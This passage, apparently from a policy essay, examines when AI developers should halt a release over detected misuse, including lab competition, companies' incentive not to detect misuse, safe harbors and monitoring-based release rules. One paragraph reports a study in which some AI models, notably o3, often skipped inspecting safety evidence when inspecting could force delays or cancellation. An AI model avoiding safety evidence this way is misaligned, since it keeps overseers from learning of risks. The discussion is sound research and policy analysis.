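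The objection is much weaker for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud. A developer that tried to prevent every conceivable minor misuse beforehand would release almost nothing.

### Defenders and rivals

Other critics worry that developers will halt useful models because of anecdotes. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that highly committal AI policies should require strong evidence of risk. That principle is sensible for a permanent ban, but a temporary halt should require less evidence because a developer can reverse it within weeks. Similarly, a doctor needs less evidence to order a test than to operate.

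Halting can also do harm if defenders need the model. Karnofsky notes that AI may prove at least as useful for finding and repairing software flaws as for exploiting them, though he doesn't think anyone can assume this, especially in the short run. A delay that left hospitals with unrepaired software could do more harm than it prevented. The developer should include the loss from delay in $B$ and, where possible, avoid it by giving the model to trusted defenders first. Hospitals' security teams would then continue their work while the halt delayed public access.

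Competition between laboratories is a harder problem. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory alone would mostly change who was in the lead. It wanted several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It warned that companies could easily hide training runs and that the incentive to cheat would be enormous.

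This argument applies much less to halting a single release over misuse. A company can't sell a model to the public in secret, even if it can hide a training run. A few weeks' delay also gives up far less than a pause in development. If a competitor offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, the rule already accounts for this through $r$, but the developer has to show that the competitor's model is equally useful to the offender, since a model of similar general ability may still be worse at the offender's task.

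Shared safety standards would weaken the objection further, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for them. If these standards covered misuse, a confirmed weakness in one company's model could lead its competitors to test their own models for it. The company that found the weakness would then be less likely to lose customers for reporting it.

### The incentive not to look

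The most serious objection to halting a release when misuse is detected is that it rewards a company for detecting less. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone is seriously misusing a model, and confirming it would trigger a halt that costs the company $100 million. A monitor that catches 80 percent of such misuse has an expected cost of $24 million in halted releases, compared with $6 million for one that catches 20 percent, which is probably also cheaper to run.

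Companies in other industries have also had legal reasons to avoid recording problems. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies about engineers who put safety concerns in emails, because opposing lawyers may later use the emails in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in cyber insurance, where companies have hidden the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and argues that there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently.

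A company could also make detection technically impossible and cite privacy as the reason. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) raises this possibility for gradual harm to users, such as unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, and argues that a developer with a duty of care violates it by failing to find out about such harm. The same argument could apply to misuse that hurts strangers, although a developer's legal duty to them may be weaker. Zero data retention may sometimes be acceptable, but a company that offers it should have to show that it can still detect the most serious misuse.

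An experiment on AI models suggests that the consequences of inspecting safety evidence can strongly affect whether a model inspects it. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked four models to decide whether to launch an imaginary product and let them inspect safety evidence first. When inspection was free and carried no obligations, every model inspected every time. When inspection could create a duty to fix problems and lead to delay or cancellation, OpenAI's o3 inspected in only 40 percent of cases. With the duty but no threat of cancellation, it inspected in 86 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always inspected.

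These percentages don't predict what a developer would do, because they describe language models rather than companies and because Tafveez chose some of the scenarios for models' earlier reluctance to inspect in them. They are still some reason to avoid a rule that automatically cancels a release after any finding. A confirmed case could instead require an investigation and a short delay, with a longer halt only if the case met the published standard.

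Legal protection could also encourage companies to report risks. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which would protect companies from some liability when they report risks early. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends anonymous reports to a government database, but warns against giving companies blanket immunity in return for a safety certificate. Complete immunity would make companies less afraid to report misuse, but it would also give them less reason to prevent it.

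Governments can also require companies to look for evidence of misuse. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require monitoring and incident reports sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. When Casper and colleagues compared the EU and six countries in February 2025, only the EU had a law requiring developers to report on how people used their models after release.

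The best remedy is probably to make a release depend on how well the developer has looked for misuse. Suppose the developer starts with a 0.6 percent probability of the $50 billion harm, above the 0.4 percent threshold, and that if the danger were real, somebody would already be misusing the current model. If the developer's monitoring would detect such misuse 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.48 percent, and the developer still has to halt. If it would detect the misuse 50 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.3 percent, and the release can go ahead. The developer needs a detection rate of at least about a third to justify the release, which gives it a commercial reason to improve its monitoring.

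Someone other than the developer has to measure that rate, since the company would now benefit from exaggerating it. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They could run the planted-account tests and would be well placed to notice if the company stopped looking for a kind of misuse shortly before a launch.
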